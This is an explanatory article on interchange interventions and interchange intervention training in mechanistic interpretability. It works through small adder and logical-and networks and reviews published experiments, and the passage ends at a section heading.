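# Training neural networks on counterfactual labels, and the problem of internal states no input can produce

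## What is an interchange intervention?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part takes on a different input, lets the computation finish, and observes the output. The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, still count interventions of this kind as the main tool for claims about mechanism. Since 2021, researchers have also trained networks on such swaps, adjusting a network until its output after each swap matches the output that a chosen algorithm would give. This method, called interchange intervention training (IIT), is meant to produce a network that computes its answers in a way people specified beforehand and can follow.

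Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every number in it, but understanding the network still takes experiments. Stanford AI Lab notes in a post on these methods that one can follow a model's arithmetic step by step and still not know whether the model is safe to deploy or treats all groups fairly. Answering those questions calls for a description in larger pieces than single multiplications, and a way to check that description against the network.

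### Internal states and causal models

A network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A layer's outputs are called its activations, one for each unit or neuron, and they change with the input. The internal state of a network is its activations during one run, either at a single layer or across all layers.

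The coarser description is a structural causal model (causal model for short). It has variables, a range of possible values for each, and equations that compute variables from other variables, called their parents. Input variables have no parents. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it are then computed from that value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that a network fits the same definition, with neurons as the variables and weighted sums as the equations. A researcher can therefore make corresponding interventions in the network and the causal model and compare the results. The smaller, more readable model is called the high-level causal model.

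Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the adding of three digits, x, y and z, as their example. A person might add the first two and then add the third to the partial sum. As a causal model:

S₁ = x + y

w = z

S₂ = S₁ + w

S₂ is the output. A network that adds three digits correctly may not work this way, and its answers alone cannot show whether it does, because every correct method gives the same sums.

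### One swap, with numbers

Suppose the base input, on which the run takes place, is (1, 2, 3), and the source input, from which the researcher copies, is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, the base gives S₁ = 3 and an output of 6, while the source gives S₁ = 9 and an output of 15. If the base is run again with S₁ fixed at 9, the third digit is still 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This output, which is not the correct sum for either input, is the counterfactual label. The adding procedure gives it when the partial sum comes from the source and everything else comes from the base.

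Two different networks can share a hidden layer of three neurons whose weights give h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z and h₃ = z. One network outputs h₁ + h₃ and the other outputs h₂, so both compute x + y + z correctly on every input. The table shows what happens to each network in the swap, with h₁ in the role of S₁.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output of the h₁ + h₃ network | Output of the h₂ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
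| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Base, with h₁ copied from the source | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

In the last row, h₂ stays at 6 because it depends on the input digits and not on h₁. The first network outputs 12, the counterfactual label. The second network still outputs 6 because h₁ has no connection to its output.

Researchers copy the value for h₁ from a second run, rather than choosing an arbitrary number, because the copied value has a definite meaning. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the source input and the high-level model together determine that meaning. The 9 in h₁ stands for a partial sum of 9 because the source input gives S₁ = 9. The same operation is often called "activation patching", but Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability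 methods, that this term also covers zeroing activations, adding noise to them and setting them to values far from the usual ones.

### Alignment, causal abstraction and the accuracy score

The swap in the network required first deciding which part of it corresponds to S₁. An assignment of high-level variables to parts of the network is called an alignment, a term unrelated here to aligning AI systems with human aims. In the adder, the alignment assigns S₁ to h₁ and w to h₃, and leaves h₂ unaligned. A different alignment is a different hypothesis and can fail even when this one succeeds.

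One successful swap is weak evidence, so the definition of success ranges over all of them. Write C for the causal model, N for the network, V for a high-level variable and Π(V) for the part of the network that the alignment assigns to V. Let C(b; V ← s) stand for the output of C on base input b when V has the value it takes on source input s, and read N(b; Π(V) ← s) in the same way. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, under the given alignment, when for each aligned variable V

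C(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) )  for all inputs b and s.

The function κ only translates the network's raw output into the terms of the causal model. For example, if a classifier outputs a score for each class, κ picks the class with the highest score. In words, the same swap has the same effect in both models for any two inputs. Which input is the base and which is the source also matters. With (4, 5, 6) as base and (1, 2, 3) as source, the label is 3 + 6 = 9, not 12.

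With digits from 0 to 9, the adder has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. The network that outputs h₁ + h₃ passes on all of them, because after a swap of h₁ its output is the source's partial sum plus the base's third digit, which is the label. The same reasoning applies to w when h₃ is swapped. The causal model is therefore a causal abstraction of that network.

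Trained networks rarely pass everywhere, and a graded measure is more use in practice. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the equality holds:

IIA = (1 / n²) × Σ over all b and s of 1{ C(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) ) }

where n is the number of inputs and the term 1{…} counts 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it fails. An IIA of 1 means causal abstraction for that variable. For realistic inputs the number of pairs is enormous, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample.

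The h₂ network gets every sum right but has a very low IIA when S₁ is aligned with h₁. Under that alignment, its output after a swap matches the label only if the two inputs have the same partial sum, which is true of 6.7% of pairs. These matches are due to chance, which is a reason to compare any IIA figure with the one chance alone would give.

### Why reading a variable does not show its use

An older and simpler way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the variable from the network's activations on many inputs. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the variable.

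A network can contain a value without using it, as the h₂ network shows. The network and its weights come from an appendix in which Geiger and colleagues make this point about probing. A probe on h₁ recovers x + y without error, and a probe on h₃ recovers z, but neither neuron affects the output. Someone relying on probes would conclude that the network computes x + y and then adds z to get the answer. The network does compute x + y in h₁, but it never adds z to that sum, and the output comes from h₂ alone.

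The example is artificial, but trained language models behave similarly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encode linguistic properties the task did not require. In synthetic tasks, probes could recover such properties well above chance even when the properties were only random noise in the data. More recent work on large language models has found that activations can encode the correct answer when the output is wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that on letter-counting questions, a probe can recover the right count from earlier layers when the model outputs the wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer picked the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about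 2% for guessing.

Despite these results, probes can help researchers find where a swap might be worth trying. But a probe provides only correlational evidence, whereas a swap lets researchers change the state and measure what follows.

### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

In the adder, each variable has its own neuron, but in a trained network a single neuron may carry part of several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network for logical "and". Its inputs are zeros and ones, its two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with a positive number meaning "true". The network is right on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for the first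 input gives the counterfactual label "true". Copying neuron h₁ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, or "false". Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before copying makes its two coordinates equal to the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives 0.08, or "true". This intervention works because it changes both neurons, and the variable is spread across them.

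In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding it. DAS starts from some rotation R, performs swaps in the rotated coordinates, compares the network's outputs with the counterfactual labels, and adjusts R by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps that trains networks in the first place. In symbols, the state after a swap is

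h_new = R⁻¹( (I − D) R h_base + D R h_source )

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix with ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. The copied part is therefore a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations, and no longer a set of neurons. The gain can be large. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, whereas the best alignment from an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached 0.60.

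A search this flexible needs controls. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on an untrained network that performed at chance, it could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of checking prices against an upper and a lower limit. Of the four high-level causal models they tried, two reached an IIA at or above the language model's own accuracy on the task, 0.85, and the other two peaked at about 0.72. Those last two already scored about 0.60 with a random rotation in place of the learned one, so learning the rotation added only about 0.12.

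DAS changes only R and keeps the network's weights frozen, so the network's outputs on ordinary inputs stay the same. IIT uses the same swaps and counterfactual labels to change the weights, so whatever the network learns from the swaps remains when it runs without them.

### Natural, rare and unreachable states

The kind of state a swap creates therefore matters. A natural state is one that the network produces, without intervention, on an input from the data distribution. For example, the adder produces (3, 6, 3) on (1, 2, 3). A rare state also comes from a permitted input, but one that seldom occurs or happens to be missing from the training data. The state (18, 27, 9), which only the input (9, 9, 9) produces, could be rare. An unreachable state is one that no permitted input produces.

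A common argument for interchange interventions, which Mueller and colleagues trace through several earlier papers, is that they set each component only to values it would really take. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a similar restriction into their formal theory, where a value inside the network corresponds to a high-level value only if some input produces it. Some input does produce the part that the researcher copies, but there may not be one that produces the whole state after the swap. After the swap in the table, the hidden layer holds (9, 6, 3). On every real input h₂ equals h₁ + h₃, and 9 + 3 is not 6, so no three digits can produce that state. If h₂ were removed from the layer, the problem would disappear, because the input (4, 5, 3) produces h₁ = 9 and h₃ = 3.

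Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such experiments rest on a basic but often untested assumption that intervened states are realistic. They found that several common methods produce states outside the natural distribution. In the adder that outputs h₁ + h₃, the clash does no harm because h₂ has no weight in the output, but training can change the output weights.

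## How does training on counterfactual labels work?

Interchange intervention training (IIT) turns each swap into a training example. An ordinary supervised example pairs an input with its correct answer, while an IIT example consists of a base input, a source input and a variable to swap, with the counterfactual label as the target. For the three-digit adder, one example has base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) and the variable S₁, with 12 as the target. Geiger and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

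### What the researcher decides first

The researcher has to write down the causal model and choose the alignment before training starts, because the procedure doesn't discover either of them. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts IIT with a method in which the learner gets no causal model and has to predict the effects of interventions from those of earlier ones.

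In IIT, the alignment specifies where the network should learn to store a variable, whereas in tests of a finished network it is a guess about where the variable is already stored. Geiger and colleagues used IIT on a network that steers an agent through a grid according to written commands. The part of the network that reads the command and the grid passes 100 numbers to the part that outputs the moves. The researchers assigned the first 50 numbers to the vertical distance between agent and target and the other 50 to the horizontal distance, then trained the network to store each distance in its assigned half.

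On the grid task, the choice of mapping substantially affected performance. On an image task, aligning variables with layers close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the same preparation to forecast glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, aligning parts of the network with nodes in a causal graph.

### One training step

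Each step of training then runs as follows.

1. Pick a base input b, a source input s and a high-level variable V.
2. Make the swap in the causal model to get the counterfactual label.
3. Run the network on s and keep the activations in Π(V), the part aligned with V.
4. Run the network on b, overwrite Π(V) with the kept activations, and let the later layers finish the computation.
5. Measure how far the network's output is from the counterfactual label.
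6. Work backwards from that error and adjust the network's weights to make it smaller.

The causal model only supplies the label. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this loop in which the causal model runs with gradients switched off and only the network's weights change. Their paper presents *INTERPBENCH*, a collection of small networks trained to implement known algorithms.

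This step takes little code. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a code library for interventions and illustrates it on GPT-2, a small language model. The base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the counterfactual label is "Rome". The paper uses this label to train a DAS rotation. For IIT, one more command makes the model's own weights trainable, all 124,439,808 of them in the example in *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024). That example backpropagates from the sum of the outputs after the swap, so actual training would still need a loss that compares the outputs with the label.

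### The loss

With the notation from the definition of causal abstraction, the loss for one variable V is

L_IIT(V) = Σ over all b and s of Loss( C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) )

This is the definition of causal abstraction with the equals sign replaced by a measure of distance. A distance is necessary because gradient descent needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the weights. IIA only counts matches, and a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the count. The function κ, which translated the network's raw scores into an answer, is no longer needed because the loss uses the raw scores directly.

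A common choice for Loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. The loss on a swap is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

A causal model with several intermediate variables gets one such loss for each of them. While one variable is under intervention, the causal model computes the others in the usual way. Geiger and colleagues combine these losses with the ordinary task loss, in which the network runs without any swap and y_b is the correct answer for b:

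L = Σ over b of Loss( y_b, N(b) ) + Σ over V of L_IIT(V)

In their experiment on comparing the meanings of two sentences, they gave every term a weight of 1. Gupta and colleagues also set both weights to 1, but they update the network separately after each loss instead of adding the losses. They keep the ordinary loss so that the network does not fit the swaps at the expense of the task. The sum over all pairs already includes the task, because when base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the label is the ordinary answer. But only one in every thousand of the adder's pairs is of this kind, so a random sample would include few of them.

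If L_IIT reached zero, the causal model would be a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the aligned variable and the inputs in the sum. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero. If the chosen loss is zero only when the network's output translates into the label, the network then gives the label on every swap, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

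A network can give the right answer after every swap while its loss is still above zero, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in an answer that is already right. Geiger and colleagues consider this an advantage because losses do not reach zero in practice.

### Which pairs to train on

The full sum is too large for most tasks, so researchers have to choose which swaps the network trains on. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues drew 50,000 base inputs and 20 sources for each, and reused the same million pairs in every pass through the data. They tried to choose the sources so that half of them would change the causal model's answer, because when a swap leaves the answer unchanged, a network that ignores the copied activations still gets the label right.

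It is less clear how much the pairing matters in general. On the grid task, the way pairs were formed affected performance, but the question was left to later research. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) addresses the related problem of locating variables in a network. Its experiments varied the pairing of base and source separately from the training target, and the coupling that a counterfactual dataset supplies helped little on its own. That result may not carry over to IIT, where the swaps also change the weights.

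### How the error reaches both runs

The usual way to compute the adjustments is backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. An ordinary run has one path back to the input, and a swap adds a second.

Above the swap, only one computation is going on, the one that started from the base and now contains the copied part. At the swap the path divides. The share of the error that belongs to the copied activations goes back through the run on the source, where the network computed them. The share that belongs to everything else goes back through the run on the base. Both runs use the same weights, so a weight below the swap can receive two contributions. Write h_P for the copied part and h_R for the rest of the layer. For a weight θ below the swap, the chain rule gives

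∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂h_P × ∂h_P(s)/∂θ + ∂L/∂h_R × ∂h_R(b)/∂θ

The first term depends on θ's role in the source run, and the second on its role in the base run. The swap overwrites the base run's own h_P, so no error flows back through it. No error flows back through the source run's h_R either.

In the adder, with (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, the weights leading into h₁ would change in response to the digits 4 and 5, and the weights leading into h₃ would change in response to the digit 3. Each weight leading into the hidden layer feeds only one neuron, so it receives at most one contribution. In a deeper network, a first-layer weight usually influences both the copied part and the rest, so it receives both contributions.

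Training can therefore repair a failed swap in more than one place, and the loss does not determine which repair is right. Training can change what the network writes into the aligned part, what it computes alongside that part, or how the later layers use the two together. If the software treated the copied activations as fixed numbers, the first option would be unavailable.

### Swaps between variables of the same type

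When several variables in a causal model hold the same kind of value, a value can go from one variable into another. Geiger and colleagues call this typed interchange intervention training. They used it on a task with four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid, where the top-left digit selects which of the other three the network has to name. A top-left digit from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right.

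The causal model has four variables, one for the identity of each digit, and each takes a value from 0 to 9. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into four quadrants, each directly above the image it corresponds to, and aligned one variable with each quadrant. Because the quadrants have the same shape, the contents of one fit into any other.

Write V′ ← V(s) for an intervention that gives V′ in the base the value that V has on the source. The typed loss is

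L_typed = Σ over V, V′, b and s of Loss( C(b; V′ ← V(s)), N(b; Π(V′) ← Π(V)(s)) )

When V and V′ are the same variable, this is an ordinary swap. With four variables, each pair of inputs allows 16 swaps instead of 4.

Suppose the base shows 2 at top left, 7 at top right, 8 at bottom left and 1 at bottom right, and the source shows 8, 4, 3 and 5 in the same order. The base's pointer selects the top right, so its ordinary answer is 7.

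| Copied from the source | Overwritten in the base | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (4) | Top right | 4 |
| Bottom left (3) | Top right | 3 |
| Bottom right (5) | Top left | 8 |

In the last row the copied 5 becomes the pointer, and a 5 selects the bottom-left digit of the base.

The middle row shows what typing adds. The benchmark's training images leave certain digits out of certain positions. For example, none has a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. An ordinary swap into the top-right quadrant only brings in activations from another top-right digit, so it never supplies a 3. A typed swap can take a 3 from the bottom left, where 3s occur. Geiger and colleagues found typing crucial for performance on test images with the missing combinations.

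### A network for "and", before training

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units are

V₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

V₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and its output is "true" if the score V₁ + V₂ − 1 is above 0. In the causal model, one variable holds x₁, the other holds x₂, and the output is "true" if both are true. The alignment assigns the first variable to V₁ and the second to V₂.

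Four inputs are possible, so the network has four natural states.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | V₁ | V₂ | Score | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true | true |

The network answers all four correctly but fails some of the swaps. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 swaps. The network gives the counterfactual label on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25%. These are the six it gets wrong:

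| Unit copied | Base | Source | State after the swap | Score | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.50) | −0.05 | false | true |
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | false | true |
| V₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0 | false | true |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.50) | −0.05 | false | true |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0 | false | true |
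| V₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | false | true |

The failures all occur because each hidden unit mostly follows its own input but also picks up 0.05 from the other input. On the input (1, 1), both units need this extra 0.05 for their sum to reach the threshold of 1. If V₁ comes from a run where x₂ was 0, its extra 0.05 is missing and the sum is only 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. The network therefore relies on V₁ carrying a little information about x₂, which the causal model rules out.

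Four of the six failures have a score of exactly 0, and they fail only because a score must be above 0 to count as "true". If a score of 0 also counted as "true", the IIA would be 30 out of 32, or 93.75%. The other two failures, the swaps that produce (0.45, 0.50), fail under either rule.

### The update

The training step uses the state (0.45, 0.50), which comes from copying V₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). In the causal model, the copy makes the first variable true and the second is already true, so the label is "true". The network's score for this state is −0.05, so its output is "false".

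The new weights that Geiger and colleagues publish fit a single step on the cross-entropy loss with a learning rate of 0.1. This loss and rate are inferred from the following arithmetic. A score of −0.05 gives "true" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.05) = 0.4875. The target is 1, so the shortfall is 0.5125, which multiplied by the learning rate gives 0.05125. Each parameter then changes by 0.05125 times the derivative of the score with respect to that parameter.

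| Parameter | Before | Effect on the score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x₁ to V₁ | 0.45 | 1 (x₁ is 1 in the source) | 0.5012 |
| Weight from x₂ to V₁ | 0.05 | 0 (x₂ is 0 in the source) | 0.05 |
| Weight from x₁ to V₂ | 0.05 | 0 (x₁ is 0 in the base) | 0.05 |
| Weight from x₂ to V₂ | 0.50 | 1 (x₂ is 1 in the base) | 0.5512 |
| Weight from V₁ to the output | 1 | 0.45 (value of V₁) | 1.0231 |
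| Weight from V₂ to the output | 1 | 0.50 (value of V₂) | 1.0256 |
| Constant in the score | −1 | 1 | −0.9488 |

All seven results match the published parameters to the last digit. The first four rows show the division at the swap, with the weights into V₁ changing according to the source and the weights into V₂ according to the base. No weight receives two contributions because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the network is too small. Making (1, 0) the base and copying V₂ from (0, 1) would produce the same state, the same label and the same update.

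With the new weights, the swap used for training scores about 0.13, so the output is now "true". The other failures are fixed too. The second failed swap that produced (0.45, 0.50) also scores 0.13, and the remaining four score about 0.18. Every swap labeled "false" still scores −0.28 or lower. The IIA is now 100%, so the causal model has become a causal abstraction of the network after one step on one swap. The four ordinary answers are unchanged, although their scores are different. The loss on the training swap has only fallen from about 0.72 to 0.63, which also shows that IIA can be perfect without zero loss.

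The update strengthened the main connections and lowered the threshold until the network no longer needed the extra 0.05 that each unit gets from the other input. The two weights that supply this extra amount did not change, so all of it remains.

It did so by training on a combination missing from the table of natural states, V₁ = 0.45 with V₂ = 0.50. V₁ is 0.45 only on the input (1, 0), where V₂ is 0.05, and V₂ is 0.50 only on the input (0, 1), where V₁ is 0.05. Geiger and colleagues note in the caption to their drawing of this step that no input could produce this state.

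## What has this training achieved?

The network for "and" gave the right answers before training, so testing it could not show whether IIT helps a network do its task. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues tested this on three larger problems: pictures of digits, commands in a grid world, and pairs of sentences. In each, the test data combined familiar elements in ways not found in the training data. The researchers measured every network's ordinary accuracy and its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

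They also compared IIT with two simpler ways of using the same causal model. Multi-task training attaches a small classifier to each aligned part of the network, then trains the classifier and the network together so that the classifier predicts the variable assigned to that part. Data augmentation cuts a piece out of one input, pastes it into another, and uses the causal model to label the result. Augmentation never changes an internal state directly, because every state comes from running the network on an actual input.

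### Pointing at digits

Each image in the MNIST-PVR task shows four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three to name. The network is ResNet18, an 18-layer image model. Its training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. These combinations appear only in the test. All figures are percentages.

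| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typing | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

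Guessing randomly among ten digits would score about 10%, so a network that scores 0% has learned something systematically wrong. It has probably learned which digits are never the answer at each position.

The two IIT rows differ only in typing, which lets a swap move a digit from one position to another. Without typing, the network reached the highest IIA on the training images but still failed the test, so swapping internal states was not enough to solve the task. It was not necessary either, since augmentation reached 90.90% without it. Both typed IIT and augmentation can put a digit in a position where it never appeared in the original images.

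IIT still did better than augmentation, by 3 percentage points. Geiger and colleagues attribute the difference to the augmented data, in which some digits remain too rare in some positions. The comparison includes only one figure for each method and no spread over repeated runs, so a gap this size is weak evidence that IIT is better.

### Swapped quadrants and composite images

Most of the swapped states in the MNIST-PVR experiment were probably close to natural ones, because of where Geiger and colleagues made the swap. The experiment's success therefore may not show that training on unreachable states is safe, let alone useful.

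They copied quadrants of the layer after the first pooling step. In the standard ResNet18 design, each value in that layer depends on a window of the image only 11 pixels wide. A window centered in one quadrant reaches at most 5 pixels into the next, and MNIST digits usually have a blank margin of about 4 pixels. Copying the quadrant for a 3 into another run should therefore give almost the same state as pasting the picture of the 3 into the other image and running the network on the result. That composite image is a valid input for the task, even if the training set has none like it.

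This is an inference from the architecture. Geiger and colleagues did not report how far the swapped states were from those of composite images, but several of their results are consistent with it. Standard training produced an IIA of 88.80% on the training images, although it included no swaps. Augmentation, which trains on actual composites, raised IIA on the test images to 92.00%. Alignments closer to the output, where each value depends on much more of the image, did not work. That could also be because the network had already mixed information from the four digits by those layers.

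If the inference is right, MNIST-PVR mostly tests training on missing combinations and provides little evidence about what happens when a network trains on states that no image could produce.

### Finding a target in a grid

In ReaSCAN, the network receives a written command and a small grid world, and must output the sequence of actions that takes an agent to the target object. Besides the horizontal and vertical distances, Geiger and colleagues aligned three variables, the target's size, color and shape, each with 25 of the 75 numbers that the network computes at the noun in the command.

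There were four test sets. The first has commands about yellow squares, while training included yellow circles and red squares but no yellow squares. The second has small cylinders, while training included big cylinders and other small shapes. The third puts the target to the south-west of the agent. The fourth requires routes of 11 to 13 actions, while training routes had at most 10. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

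| Missing from training | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 55.98 | 76.91 | 74.12 | 80.37 |
| Small cylinders | 41.67 | 39.46 | 65.65 | 74.84 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 14.72 |
| Routes longer than 10 actions | 5.72 | 9.05 | 10.20 | 25.82 |

IIT clearly helped with small cylinders, but it scored slightly below multi-task training on yellow squares. By itself it hardly helped with south-west targets or long routes, and even the two methods combined failed on about 85% of south-west targets and 74% of long routes. The combination's IIA on those two test sets was 11.79% and 8.49%, so the causal model did not describe the network there.

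The south-west result is odd because swaps can supply the missing direction. If the target is to the north-west in the base and to the south-east in the source, copying the source's vertical distance into the base gives a counterfactual label for a south-west route. If the training pairs included such cases, the network was trained on south-west routes in swapped states and still failed on real south-west inputs.

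One possible reason is that the part of the network that outputs the actions also reads the command and the grid directly. After the swap, it still reads the base's grid, where the target is to the north-west. On a real input the grid and the stored distances agree, so the swaps used in training may have been too different from the test. Geiger and colleagues did not investigate this, and they ran no augmentation on ReaSCAN that could show whether real south-west examples would have been enough.

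### Comparing two sentences

In MQNLI, a synthetic dataset, the network classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases, which it uses to compute the relation between the whole sentences. In the example, happily eating stale bread entails eating bread.

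An earlier study found that BERT, a 12-layer language model, reached about 90% accuracy on this dataset after training but only partly represented such relations between phrases. Geiger and colleagues expected BERT to solve the task if IIT taught it the missing part. They aligned the variable with the vector above the verb in the first sentence, trying different layers. When they aligned it at layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA both came close to 100%. Accuracy was lower at earlier layers, perhaps because little information has passed between the two sentences by then.

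Augmentation, which replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, also gave perfect accuracy. But Geiger and colleagues describe its IIA as very low and conclude that a network needs IIT to solve the task in an interpretable way.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. IIA measures agreement under one alignment, which here puts the variable above a particular verb. IIT trains the network to store the relation there, while augmentation doesn't constrain where it is stored. A network trained on augmented data might compute the same relation somewhere else. Checking this would require searching over other alignments, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS). On MNIST-PVR, the architecture keeps each digit in its own quadrant early on, which could explain why augmentation produced a high IIA there.

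IIT had little or no advantage in accuracy on the two tasks where the researchers could make new inputs by cutting and pasting. Its more distinctive result is that a variable ends up in a place in the network chosen beforehand.

### Imitating a larger network

Before the conference paper appeared, members of the same group had used IIT without a hand-written causal model. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied it to distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". They made matching swaps in both networks and trained the student to produce the same output as the teacher after the swaps.

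The teacher was the 12-layer BERT. The table shows results for a 6-layer student, averaged over 15 runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, and SQuAD tests question answering.

| Measure | Standard distillation | Best version with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.69 | 13.45 |
| Average GLUE score | 75.80 | 77.14 |
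| Exact answers on SQuAD | 70.23% | 71.96% |

The gains are modest but consistent. Wu and colleagues report that their student reaches 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, a well-known distilled model, with 97% less training data. Standard distillation on the same small dataset already reaches 95%, so most of that performance doesn't come from the swaps.

A hand-written causal model defines the intended answer after any swap, but when a teacher supplies the counterfactual label, the label is just whatever the teacher outputs. In this experiment, each swap replaced about 30% of the word vectors in one student layer and the matching teacher layers. Some of the resulting states may be ones that no text would produce. If so, the student learned to copy the teacher's behavior in states where there was no reason to want that behavior.

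### Explaining a classifier

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used IIT to explain one network with another. Their test case was a classifier that gives restaurant reviews one to five stars. They wanted to predict how its output would change if the same review had, for example, praised the food instead of criticizing it.

The benchmark has 15,089 texts, made up of 2,299 original reviews and versions that people edited to change one opinion, such as the one about food. The proxy is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training it runs on the original review, but the part of its state assigned to food comes from another review with the desired opinion. It learns to match the classifier's output on the edited review. The label therefore comes from running the classifier on a real text, even though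 the proxy is in a swapped state.

For a BERT classifier, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual change in the output scores. The proxy trained with IIT reduced this to 0.45. When Wu and colleagues removed the IIT loss but kept the rest of the training, the error rose to 0.79, so the improvement depended on IIT.

But a proxy trained without swaps, which receives the review plus a token that stands for the change, also had an error of 0.45. As with augmentation, a method that worked through the input alone did about as well on the main measure.

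Wu and colleagues see IIT's advantage as knowing where the proxy keeps its information about each topic. In an example review, they traced the influence of single words through the part assigned to noise, and "loud" stood out. In the part assigned to service, "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, but so did "delicious", which belongs to food. Proxies trained without IIT showed no such separation.

### Letters inside word pieces

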